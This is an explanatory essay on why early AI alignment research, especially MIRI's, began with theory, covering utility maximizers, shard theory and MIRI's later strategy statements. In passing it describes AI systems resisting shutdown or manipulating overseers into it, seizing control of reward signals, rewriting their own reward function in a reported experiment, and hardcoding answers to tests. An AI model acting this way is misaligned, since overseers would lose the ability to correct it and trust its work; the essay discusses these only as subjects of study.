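# Why AI Safety Research Began with Theory: Later Accounts and the Documentary Record

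## What needs explaining, and the five explanations on offer

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence to act on the values of the people it serves. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the subject, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Researchers worry that people might be unable to correct a system that is more capable than they are and pursues something they did not intend. Research on the problem began in the early 2000s, well before any such system existed. For more than a decade, the best-known work was philosophy and mathematics, and very little of it involved training an AI system and observing its behavior. Since 2022, several participants have given conflicting accounts of why.

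Most of the argument concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The other leading figure of the early period is Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher.

### The basic ideas

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems. It uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Programmers do not write the rules the network follows, and the finished network may work very well without anyone being able to say how. Neural networks are decades old, but Burden et al. date their breakthrough to 2012, when better hardware let researchers build them at a much larger scale. Neural networks then succeeded at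 image recognition, Atari games and Go. Language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, came later.

An expected utility maximizer is something quite different: a mathematical description of a chooser. It scores every possible outcome with one fixed function U, its utility function, and picks the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability:

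expected utility of action a = sum over all outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o)

Suppose a factory controller's utility is the number of paperclips made today. It can run the old machine, which yields 100 for certain, or the new one, which has a 60% chance of yielding 200 and a 40% chance of yielding none. The old machine's expected utility is 100 and the new one's is 0.6 × 200 = 120, so the controller picks the new machine. If the new machine also poisons the river, its expected utility is still 120 and the controller still picks it, unless its utility also depends on the river. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment is a larger version of this example, in which a superintelligent system turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists interference because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

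Agent foundations is MIRI's mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would decide, handle uncertainty and reason about itself. Burden et al. describe work in which Nate Soares and colleagues asked what utility a maximizer should attach to letting people shut it down. If the value is too low, the system has reason to resist. If it is too high, the system has reason to make its overseers press the off switch. A value that leaves the system indifferent gives it an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. The researchers did not need to build a system to find this. The result applies to any maximizer, whatever its hardware or code, but much less to other systems.

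The purest maximizer in this literature is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable universe that might be producing its observations, gives simpler universes more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) acknowledged that some experts saw no path from AIXI to human-level AI, but used AIXI-like agents because the model was specific enough to support formal arguments.

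Research is theory-first if it begins with mathematical or conceptual work on idealized agents, before or instead of experiments on existing AI systems. Researchers who work this way can still value experiments. MIRI's 2015 statement of method, *MIRI's Approach*, called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient", and argued that designers must also understand why a system's search for solutions would find only satisfactory ones.

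### From 2000 to ChatGPT

The dates for MIRI's changes of direction come mostly from a strategy update that MIRI published in January 2024.

- **2000:** Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founds the Singularity Institute, later MIRI. Its aim is to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality.
- **About 2003:** Yudkowsky has given up that assumption, and the institute turns to Friendly AI, its name for an AI designed from the start to pursue good outcomes even while improving itself.
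- **About 2006 to 2012:** The institute works mainly on building communities and fields of inquiry around existential risk and better reasoning.
- **2012:** Deep learning arrives.
- **2013:** The institute takes the name MIRI and makes agent foundations its focus.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which brings the subject to a wide public.
- **2015 and 2016:** OpenAI starts work, and researchers publish competing agendas for AI safety, some of them built around machine learning.
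- **2017 to 2020:** MIRI shifts its main effort to new, engineering-heavy research, which Soares describes in December 2020 as having "largely failed".
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

MIRI's concentrated push on agent foundations thus began after the breakthrough in deep learning. A lack of neural networks therefore cannot explain it, although in 2013 a reasonable person could still think an image classifier had little to do with general intelligence. The institute had not spent the preceding years proving theorems, so there are arguably two choices to explain, the philosophical approach of the 2000s and the mathematical programme of 2013. What explains one may not explain the other.

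### Three claims that people run together

Three claims are separate: that MIRI was theory-first, that the whole field was, and that this was a mistake. Only the first two are historical.

The claim about MIRI is the easiest to establish, because MIRI described itself that way. In an October 2016 introduction for the public, MIRI (2016) wrote that its research was largely aimed at "a deeper and more formal understanding" of smarter-than-human systems and their safety requirements. The description applies only until 2017, when MIRI's engineering work began.

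Whether the field began with theory depends on who counts as part of it. Burden et al. call the work before 2014 "largely theoretical", but their account of those years deals primarily with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and that choice partly determines the answer. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wrote in 2014 that AI safety engineering consisted mostly of formal methods and testing, both applicable only to particular existing systems. If the engineers who did that work count, the theorists were a small group, unusual in their concern with AI far beyond anything yet built.

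The later boundary is also unclear. Leopold Aschenbrenner complained in 2023, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, that many alignment researchers were still doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. In a 2026 dataset compiled for *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a language model classified safety papers and posts published between 2019 and 2025, drawn from three annual reviews of the field. Of the 477 that received a score, 12% did not depend on experiments on AI models, and 52% relied on experiments that could be done with models less advanced than the leading ones. The published work of those years was therefore not mostly theory, but Aschenbrenner may still be right about many researchers, particularly since an experiment on a small model may have little to do with the systems people worry about.

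No document from 2013 can show that theory was a mistake, because that depends on what else people could have done and what one thinks they should have achieved. A choice can be reasonable given the evidence at the time and still achieve little. Alex Turner and Richard Ngo could agree on every date in the timeline, but they criticize different things. Turner, a researcher who once worked in the theoretical style, says in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that the field rests partly on "fundamentally confused ideas". Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, says in *What just happened?* (2026) that the later empirical work helped AI companies build more powerful systems under the banner of safety.

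### Five explanations and the traces they would leave

According to the maximizer explanation, researchers turned to theory because they pictured advanced AI as a utility maximizer. Turner, for example, absorbed the idea that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, produces systems that seek to maximize reward. Turner then spent thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking, and now considers the idea false. If this happened widely, research agendas of the time should present the maximizer as a forecast of what AI will be and derive their problems from that forecast. Passages that adopt it as a convenient idealization, as Muehlhauser and Hibbard did with AIXI, fit the explanation less well. Burden et al. also observe that AI research at large was moving towards models of rational agents that maximize expected value. Yet AI researchers at large kept running experiments, so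 the maximizer picture alone does not explain a preference for theory.

The paradigm explanation is that researchers expected AI to come from something other than deep learning, or believed that nobody could tell, and so avoided work tied to one method. If so, their papers and letters should show either low expectations of neural networks or open agnosticism, along with a preference for results that hold under any design. The difference matters because the success of deep learning refutes a bet against neural networks but not agnosticism about them. Agnosticism also doesn't lead to theory by itself, since one can respond to ignorance about future systems by proving general theorems, by waiting, or by building the systems. Ngo recalls people who thought meaningful work impossible without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, and he likens their reasoning to the case others made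 for building larger language models.

According to the access explanation, the AI systems of the time were either too weak for useful safety experiments or out of researchers' reach. In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares the problem to studying human medicine using only lab mice. He argues that researchers can't learn much about deception from an AI too weak to deceive anyone. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), from the AI company Anthropic, similarly suggests that many of the most serious problems might arise only in near-human-level systems and may be intractable without them. If this explanation is right, documents from the time should contain complaints about weak systems or missing computing power, and the people who made them should have taken up experiments once better systems appeared.

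The 2026 dataset lends this some support. The share of safety work for which stronger models were materially helpful but not strictly necessary nearly tripled from 2019–2022 to 2023. But only 13 of the 477 contributions depended on the most advanced models, so perhaps researchers had lacked an adequate system rather than the best one. This evidence does not cover 2005, when even the weaker models in the dataset would have been far beyond what anyone could build.

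According to the caution explanation, researchers held back from machine learning work for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. Anthropic, which decided to build large models, acknowledges the same danger and describes its own approach as a balancing act. Evidence for the explanation would be cases where researchers, because of this fear, decided against an experiment they had considered, kept results private, or refused a grant or job. The absence of experiments alone proves nothing, since there would be none whether researchers decided against them or never thought of them. Caution also cannot explain the institute's first years, when its stated aim was to speed up AI development.

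The last is the ground-up explanation, that theory came first because the aim was to design a new, safe kind of AI rather than to make existing kinds safe. If so, plans from the time should describe building an AI and express doubt that anyone can add safety to a finished system. They might also disparage neural networks, which makes this explanation easy to confuse with the paradigm explanation. The two differ in what the writer thought neural networks would fail at. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2015 they did not think gradient descent was a very promising way to make a friendly superintelligence on purpose. That is a doubt about safety, and someone can hold it while expecting neural networks to become extremely powerful. In the comments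 on an earlier essay in Ngo's series, Ngo and the longtime forum contributor Wei Dai disagree about how far MIRI meant to build such an AI itself.

The five explanations are compatible. The same person might have wanted to design an AI from scratch, been unsure which method would prevail, and thought the available systems were too weak to learn from. Some also make others more plausible. For example, someone who believes that experiments have little to teach gives up little by holding back from them.

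### Reasons, causes and later justifications

A reason, as used here, is a consideration someone gave for a choice, and a cause is what actually moved them. A mathematician who says a problem needs mathematics may be right and may also just like mathematics. A later justification is an argument someone found after choosing, perhaps sincerely. Identifying a cause requires knowing whether the person would have chosen differently without it, which documents seldom show directly. Dates are more helpful, because an argument in a memo written before the decision could have influenced it, while one that first appears ten years later is weak evidence of what anyone was thinking at the time.

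Ngo warns that researchers can easily rationalize a line of work, because the future could go in so many ways that nearly any project matters in some of them. Ngo mainly has AI companies in mind, but theorists could rationalize their work in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse others of such rationalizing when they say that, in 2015, the claim that alignment research needs AIs to study came from people who "needed an excuse to start AI companies". Their account of what they argued in 2015 is also a recollection, so it needs to be checked against what they wrote that year.

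Statements from the time also need careful reading, because the people who made them were answering the question under discussion then. In an October 2013 strategy conversation, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), MIRI's executive director Luke Muehlhauser gave several reasons for the turn to technical research, including that it attracted stronger thinkers and gained more traction with academics. Neither reason is among the five explanations. But Muehlhauser was comparing technical research with strategy research, and a good reason to prefer mathematics to strategy papers may not be a reason to prefer it to experiments.

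## Critics who blame the picture of AI as a utility maximizer

The most detailed case for the maximizer explanation comes from the people who developed shard theory, the view that training gives people and neural networks many context-dependent drives, not one overall goal. Most of the arguments have come from Alex Turner, who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, and Quintin Pope, who was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. According to TurnTrout, Turner's personal website, the pair "noticed glaring problems" in the classical arguments about alignment in early 2022 and worked out shard theory in response. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Shard Theory*, a series of posts that began that July. Their view of the field's history depends on a technical claim, that training does not produce maximizers. If that is true, researchers spent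 years studying the wrong kind of system.

### How reward builds a drive

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center CHAI, where Turner was then a postdoc, describes shards as influences on decision-making that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. Suppose a person sees a friend smile and the brain's reward center responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke, making them more likely in similar situations. With enough repetition, the person develops a friendship shard, which is active around friends and mostly inactive elsewhere.

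On this view much the same happens in a neural network under reinforcement learning. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Turner mostly has in mind a family of algorithms known as policy gradient methods, in which each press changes the network roughly like this:

change in the network's numbers = step size × advantage × direction that makes the action just taken more probable in that situation

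The advantage is how much better the outcome was than expected. Say the camera shows a bottle on the floor and the network gives "grab it" a probability of 20%. The robot grabs the bottle and bins it, the trainer presses the button, and the update raises the probability to 23%. If the outcome had been worse than expected, the advantage would have been negative and the probability would have fallen. Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier that sets the size and sign of the change, which is why Turner compares it to a learning rate in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. The formula doesn't require the network to represent reward or to want it.

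The drives depend on context because the updates happen in particular situations. TurnTrout's human example is that people tend to care more about those they can see. Your concern for your friend Bill formed mostly when he was in front of you, so seeing him activates it most reliably.

In Pope and Turner's account, planning develops later. They describe a baby that has learned to grab juice it sees. One day the juice is behind the baby, who happens to turn around, sees it and drinks. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing, and after many such episodes the baby can connect its model of the room to its reflexes and begin to compare plans. They describe shards as "bidding" at this stage. The juice shard makes plans that end in juice more likely, while another shard may favor plans that end with a friendly adult. They expect the baby to learn not to keep turning back and forth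 between the juice and the adult.

### Why Turner denies that trained systems aim at reward

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, also on TurnTrout, Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such a robot would press its own button and leave the trash on the floor. Turner argues that the robot in the example probably would not. It might learn that the button strengthens whatever it has just been doing, and it might consider pressing it. But earlier presses strengthened computations about trash and none about the button, so nothing in the network would lead it to press. A robot that cares about trash even has a reason not to press, because pressing would make it care about something else and the trash would stay where it is.

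Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't favor a desire for reward in particular, because training selects equally hard for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.

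Some theorems also show that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner thinks their conditions fail in the real world. In value iteration, for example, a large reward far away raises the estimated value of every state on the route to it, until the agent has to go there. A person who learned this way would end up crossing the world to get cocaine. Real learners do not explore every option, and one that did would soon die.

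Turner makes an exception for AIXI, which is a reward maximizer by construction, but knows of no real training process that has AIXI as its limit. This technical claim bears on the history because AIXI-like agents were among the models that theorists used for formal arguments.

The essay is narrower than its title suggests, since it analyzes only one family of algorithms. Turner allows that a system that does much of its work by searching through options as it runs may behave differently. Pope remarks in a note that the trash robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. That worry is familiar from the literature on maximizers, but it also applies to a robot that isn't one. Turner's reason for thinking the robot would leave the button alone, that an agent with goals avoids having them altered, is a familiar argument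 from the same literature.

### The historical argument, premise by premise

Put together, the remarks that Turner, Pope and like-minded critics have made about the past form an argument with four premises:

1. Early writers on AI risk pictured advanced AI as a maximizer.
2. The picture made certain problems look central, above all how to specify a utility function that is safe to maximize and how an AI could keep it while modifying itself.
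3. Those problems call for mathematics.
4. Researchers who had committed themselves to such problems discounted the evidence from trained networks.

The claim that early writers pictured a maximizer has good textual support. Turner quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom says that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", and calls the approach unpromising because such a system would end up seizing the signal. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, a forum post from 2024, discusses what Bostrom wrote about AI that writes software. As an extreme case, he imagined a programmer who states a formal criterion of success and an AI that searches until something meets it, possibly converting the planet into paperclips in the process. People now ask for code in ordinary English, and language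 models are good at doing what they mean. The post concludes that when Bostrom was writing, it was far harder to imagine a general intelligence that was not some kind of maximizer.

Turner calls Bostrom's sentence about reinforcement learning "nonsense", which is too harsh. Turner's evidence comes from policy gradient methods, but critics on the forums have pointed out that Bostrom names the algorithms he means in his book, and none of them are policy gradient methods. Turner's argument about the consequences is stronger. Bostrom used the picture of AI as a utility maximizer to dismiss a family of methods, and reinforcement learning from human ratings later became one of the main tools for making language models do what people want.

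The second premise is only half convincing. In 2022 Turner advised researchers to stop looking for objectives that are "safe to maximize", and that search makes little sense unless one expects the AI to maximize whatever objective it has. (Whether MIRI also overestimated the difficulty of giving an AI human values is a separate question, which Matthew Barnett pursues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.) But the problem of stable self-modification arises for any AI that can change itself, whatever form its motives take. Wei Dai has made this point against shard theorists, arguing that an AI with shard-like values may not stay the same when it reflects on them, and that they had not explained how things would go well in the long run. Expected utility maximizers attracted theorists partly because they come close to being stable in this respect, so the interest in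 self-modification may have led people to the maximizer, rather than the reverse.

Turner's education suggests that people at MIRI thought such problems called for mathematics. In early 2018 Turner decided to work on alignment and began going through MIRI's research guide, writing up the textbooks along the way. The write-ups on TurnTrout cover set theory, linear algebra, real analysis, logic, topology and functional analysis. There is one on reinforcement learning but none on a deep learning textbook, though deep learning's breakthrough had come six years earlier, in 2012. But in the next series of posts, Turner asked how to avert catastrophic incentives "in the utility maximization framework" and included a post on empirical results, so the framework evidently left room for experiments.

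Turner's account of where the picture came from makes the same difficulty worse. Turner guesses that control theorists in the 1950s spoke of minimizing cost, that reinforcement learning researchers spoke of maximizing reward by the 1990s, and that Bostrom repeated the phrase in 2014. If so, Bostrom got the idea from researchers who kept running experiments.

### Did researchers discount the evidence from networks?

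For the last premise, the critics mostly offer examples from the 2020s. In an essay on suggestive terminology, also on TurnTrout, Turner lists words such as "reward", "utility" and "optimal" that suggest conclusions, and says that such bad habits held back clear thinking about alignment "for years". In Turner's example, people hear that an algorithm gives an agent reward and assume that the agent finds it attractive. Turner borrows the diagnosis from an old Yudkowsky post about AI programmers who name a piece of code "understand" and then believe that it understands. A contributor to a forum debate about maximizers said that people will agree that exhaustive search is a poor idealization of an intelligent agent, but keep the beliefs they formed by reasoning from it.

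In 2023 Wei Dai asked Turner why he focused so much on Yudkowsky and MIRI. Turner answered that when he traced common beliefs about alignment to their sources, many led back to ideas from MIRI's circle. He also complained that MIRI had released roughly no technical research since 2016 that would help align AI, and said he now put little value on more theory, including shard theory. His example of an influential idea was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained networks that develop their own objectives. Turner's answer may fairly describe what alignment researchers believed in 2023, but it has little bearing on why MIRI chose mathematics in 2013, because the paper came six years later and is about machine learning.

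Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) answers a podcast interview with Yudkowsky claim by claim. Yudkowsky doubted that current methods would scale to general AI. Pope was much more optimistic because people had tried many other approaches and the current ones worked best. Yudkowsky also argued from the example of evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced humans who use contraception. Pope replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reward, whereas human values appear throughout a language model's training data. He also rejected comparisons with computer security and rocket engineering, because machine learning often behaves unlike either.

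Pope came closer to a historical claim on the podcast AXRP in June 2023, while discussing the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. Pope said that people arrived at the thesis by introspection and by "thinking in frames that very much did not predict deep learning". The host, Daniel Filan, objected that if brains learn much as neural networks do, introspection should be a fairly good method. Pope answered that introspection shows a finished mind at one moment, while the thesis is about what different kinds of training would produce.

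Much of this criticism belongs under the paradigm explanation. Pope complains that the early writers failed to foresee deep learning, and someone could have failed to foresee it without ever thinking about utility functions. In *The conscience of AI*, an Oregon State University profile, he says that many claims people made before there was "any AI worthy of the name" have proved completely mistaken. If there was nothing worth studying, early researchers who turned to theory lacked evidence from trained networks rather than ignoring it, as the access explanation would say.

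### The maximizer as a limit

Defenders of the older work reply that the maximizer was an idealization that agents approach as they become more capable, and that nobody expected early systems to resemble it. One argument is that a language model can learn what people know how to do by imitating them, but a system has to choose actions for their consequences to go far beyond that. On this view, utility maximization is the cleanest description of choosing that way. Nate Soares of MIRI made a related objection to Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. He said that training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, not a general intelligence.

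The reply weakens the first premise but does not remove it. A theorist who thinks that capable agents approach a limit is still making a prediction that could be wrong. But the reply does explain how someone could watch neural networks improve and keep working with maximizers in good conscience. It also leaves the two sides disagreeing less than their tone suggests. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* exempts systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter described a powerful AI that trains for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, Turner conceded the danger: "You train for agency, you might well get agency".

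Richard Ngo criticizes shard theory on different grounds. He denies that it is a theory, or even a hypothesis, and thinks it mainly restates something machine learning researchers often assume, that a network is a collection of heuristics. His larger complaint is that its advocates are so eager to refute the rational maximizer that they neglect the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. For example, people sometimes start with ordinary sympathy for others, notice that it is inconsistent, systematize it and become strict utilitarians. Turner answered that he had once written about the question in some detail, but had got stuck and burned out before he could get past introductory material.

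Ngo's objection matters for the history because the theorists worried about agents at the far end of that process. Shard theory mostly covers the beginning, and even there Pope and Turner expect learning to remove the baby's dithering. If the pressure towards coherent plans continues as a system grows more capable, the maximizer may have been a reasonable thing to study in 2013, but if it fades early, Turner is right about the wasted hours. Shard theory does not yet establish which happens.

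Critics also dispute what coherence theorems imply about capable agents. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each trade and end up with its original option and less money. The theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, and so avoids such losses, chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. Defenders infer that capable agents will tend to look like maximizers. Critics reply that one of the usual conditions, that the agent can rank every pair of options, is very strong. They also argue that almost any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can range over whole histories of actions. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* adds that exact maximization is computationally intractable, so every real goal-directed system is at best a "pseudo-agent" somewhere on a spectrum that starts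 with the thermostat. The same article allows that much honing might bring a system closer to the maximizer's end. People wanted to know how far along the spectrum a trained network will get, and the theorems do not establish that.

### Where Turner and Pope stand now

In a follow-up on TurnTrout that discusses the language models of 2025, Turner still maintains that reward is not by definition what a trained system aims at, and that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings. But he withdraws one of his technical arguments from 2022. He had reasoned that a system early in its training would know nothing about reward, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models, however, learn the concept by reading a large part of the internet before reinforcement learning begins. Turner admits that he did not yet understand such models well and was picturing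 a robot with a button.

Turner therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Another reason is that models may have read that clever AIs always chase reward, and may then imitate them. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. He has proposed counting a system as one if it chooses the reward signal over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tries to influence the signal itself. The best evidence he cites is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Models often do cheat on tasks, for instance by hardcoding the answers to software tests, but Turner counts that as exploiting a badly specified task rather than pursuing reward for its own sake.

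Turner also says that alignment now seems much easier than it did in mid-2022, and he has become more confident in shard theory. He claims on his site that later experiments, including work on a network that steers a mouse through mazes to cheese, gave strong evidence that networks learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. But a maze-solver is far from the reflective agents Ngo was asking about. The undated Oregon State profile gives Pope's estimate of "pure AI doom" as less than 1%. In his 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, he estimated doom at about 5%, though the two figures may not refer to quite the same thing.

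These revisions have little bearing on the historical claim that the picture of AI as a maximizer led people into theory. Turner could be right about that and wrong about reward, or the reverse.

### Did the picture cause the choice?

The critics have shown that researchers who pictured AI as a utility maximizer also tended to work mathematically, but not that the same researchers would have worked differently if they had pictured AI another way.

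At least two other explanations fit the same pattern. The maximizer picture and the preference for mathematics could have had a common source. Burden et al. describe the 2000s as a move away from speculative futurism towards more rigorous reasoning with decision theory and Bayesian methods. People who brought those tools to the subject would have ended up with both a maximizer and theorems, and they would have been replacing speculation, not experiments. Or the preference for mathematics could have come first and led researchers to the maximizer picture. A participant in the forum debate about maximizers argued that they are popular because there are no good formal models of weaker goal-directed systems, so anyone who wants to prove something uses a maximizer.

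The most helpful evidence would date from before 2014 and show how researchers used the picture of AI as a utility maximizer. One example is the October 2013 conversation in which Yudkowsky spoke about paperclip maximizers and heuristics. The critics' own testimony comes from later. Turner entered the field in 2018, when the reading list already existed, so the thousands of hours he spent on power-seeking are evidence of how the picture reached a newcomer, not of why MIRI adopted it.

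Turner's later career is a small test of the causal claim, however, because he gave up the picture of AI as a utility maximizer. In September 2021, on AXRP (2021), he was already calling objective maximization "an unnatural or improper frame" for alignment, and he cited his own power-seeking paper, whose theorems had helped him to doubt the model. He and Pope then spent much of 2022 on shard theory, which at that stage was mostly conceptual argument, with examples involving babies, pizza and imaginary robots. Turner has explained that he turned to the maze experiments afterwards because readers kept misunderstanding the theory, he was tired of arguing about it online, and he had not yet checked whether real networks had shards.

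## How MIRI has described its own choices since 2022

MIRI and its staff hardly mention utility maximizers in their accounts of their own history. This is only weak evidence against the maximizer explanation, because people seldom report an assumption they never questioned. Since 2022 they have mostly explained why they stopped prioritizing technical research, usually saying that it was going too slowly. They have said much less about why they chose mathematics in 2013.

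The fullest official account is the January 2024 strategy update by Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive. Bourgon explains some of the institute's changes of direction. According to Bourgon, MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2023 because its leaders had lost hope of a technical solution in time and found the public more receptive than they had expected. Bourgon dates the turn to agent foundations to 2013 but gives no reason for it.

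MIRI doesn't explain its 2013 choice on its website either, but it does explain the next one, in 2017. Its leaders looked at the funding and progress of AI projects, began to worry that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and added engineering-heavy research to the existing programme. This suggests that they had seen the mathematics as longer-term work. MIRI's account also doesn't quite fit the access explanation, since its stated reason is that time was running short, not that there were finally systems worth studying.

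### Too slow, or the wrong kind?

Someone can give up on a line of research because it will not finish in time, or because it would not work however long it went on. For example, a team developing a vaccine might need fifteen years when the epidemic is five years away, or it might be studying the wrong virus.

MIRI has officially said only that its own work was too slow. In a December update on its plans and finances, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, its own and others', had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". In April of that year, Harlan Stewart, who runs the institute's newsletter, had written that MIRI was increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving the problem "in time". Neither statement implies that MIRI was wrong to work on mathematics.

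Bourgon was harsher about the field as a whole. He criticized the kind of research it was doing, writing that most of the field was working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties", or in ways that assumed those difficulties away. He included MIRI when he said that progress had been small, but presumably did not mean that agent foundations had addressed the wrong problems.

He also reported a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers. The median forecast was that general AI would arrive in nine years, and the mean was 14.6 years, with one person answering 52. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that dangerous AI would need few further ideas. Research on foundations has little chance of being finished in that time. But MIRI's leaders had already lost faith in their research by December 2020,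 before either model was released, so the models cannot be the reason.

By then they were disappointed mainly with the engineering. When Soares said that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. No official account is as blunt about agent foundations, although MIRI's website says that by 2020 its leaders doubted that any of its existing research would produce results in time.

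MIRI's reaction to better AI counts against the access explanation, at least for MIRI. If weak systems had kept the institute from experimenting, GPT-4 should have been an opportunity. Instead it helped to push the institute towards policy. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a note to Bourgon's update. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage in the long run and wanted to hire more people for empirical work. The leaders may have decided it was too late for experiments, but they do not say they had been waiting for something to experiment on.

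On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and wrote that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He blamed a lack of effort, which leaves open whether MIRI's own effort was of the right kind. Later that year, a forum user asked what MIRI's plan for solving alignment was, and a staff member answered, "we don't currently have one". The staff member added that MIRI would put everything into an idea that offered significant hope and would fund one that offered a "tiny scrap". The 2017 research had once met the higher standard, but nothing did any longer. Individual researchers still worked on agent foundations as they saw fit.

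### The end of the agent foundations team

In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI called the team's work "stellar", but Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

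A reader of the newsletter pointed out a problem with this reason. MIRI was by now campaigning for a long halt to AI development. If agent foundations was the right research and merely too slow, a halt would give it the time it needed, so MIRI had no clear reason to stop sponsoring it. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, including work that would be useful only if there was a halt. But he said its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to go on supporting it. Bensinger himself thought it was good that the research existed.

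This goes further than the newsletter did. If the leaders would consider other research that needs a halt, but not agent foundations, then lack of time was not their only doubt about it. But they may not have thought it was the wrong kind of research. According to a note in Bourgon's update, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should instead find ways to make people smarter and leave the problem to them. On that view, agent foundations could be the right research even if the people doing it had no hope of succeeding.

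Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, after a decision process that took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Several people, including some at MIRI, advised him to continue roughly the same research rather than switch to something else, and he planned to do so.

Demski mainly works on what he calls tiling, the conditions under which an AI that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe. An AI designing a successor more intelligent than itself cannot predict in detail what the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. Demski wants to find out when such trust is justified. The question arises whether or not the AI is a neural network, so his continued interest in it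 fits the agnostic version of the paradigm explanation.

Demski agrees that progress was slow, but attributes this partly to MIRI's secrecy, which kept researchers from getting outside feedback. If he is right, some of the slowness came from how MIRI organized the work rather than from the mathematics. He also recalls a feeling at MIRI that if researchers came up with something good enough, something would happen, "although what exactly was unclear, at least to me". This fits poorly with the ground-up explanation, since one would expect a researcher on a project to design a safe AI to know what the results were for.

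### What staff say about the original choice

The most favorable assessment of the theoretical work came from Duncan Sabien, in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. Sabien, who said he was giving his opinion as an employee and not the institute's, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". He wrote that it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He thought a later research push had been "absolutely the right bet" even though it came to essentially nothing.

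Sabien counts the theory as a success and the later push as a good bet that failed. He dates the push to 2020 and 2021, but by Bourgon's account MIRI was already giving up on its big programme then. Sabien either means another project or misremembers the dates by a few years. He also judges the theory more leniently than his bosses did, by whether people took up the ideas. Soares and Yudkowsky judged it by whether the ideas would help in time.

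Yudkowsky explained the method in an old blog comment, which a defender of MIRI later quoted in an argument about whether Yudkowsky had bet against neural networks. In the comment, he denied that MIRI assumed all AIs would be logical. When a subject is very confusing, he wrote, one way forward is to list the deep obstacles and then assume away "all but one" of them. MIRI chose tiling because researchers could state the problem precisely enough for several people to work on it. They posed it in first-order logic, a formal language for exact statements and proofs, knowing that logic represents real life badly.

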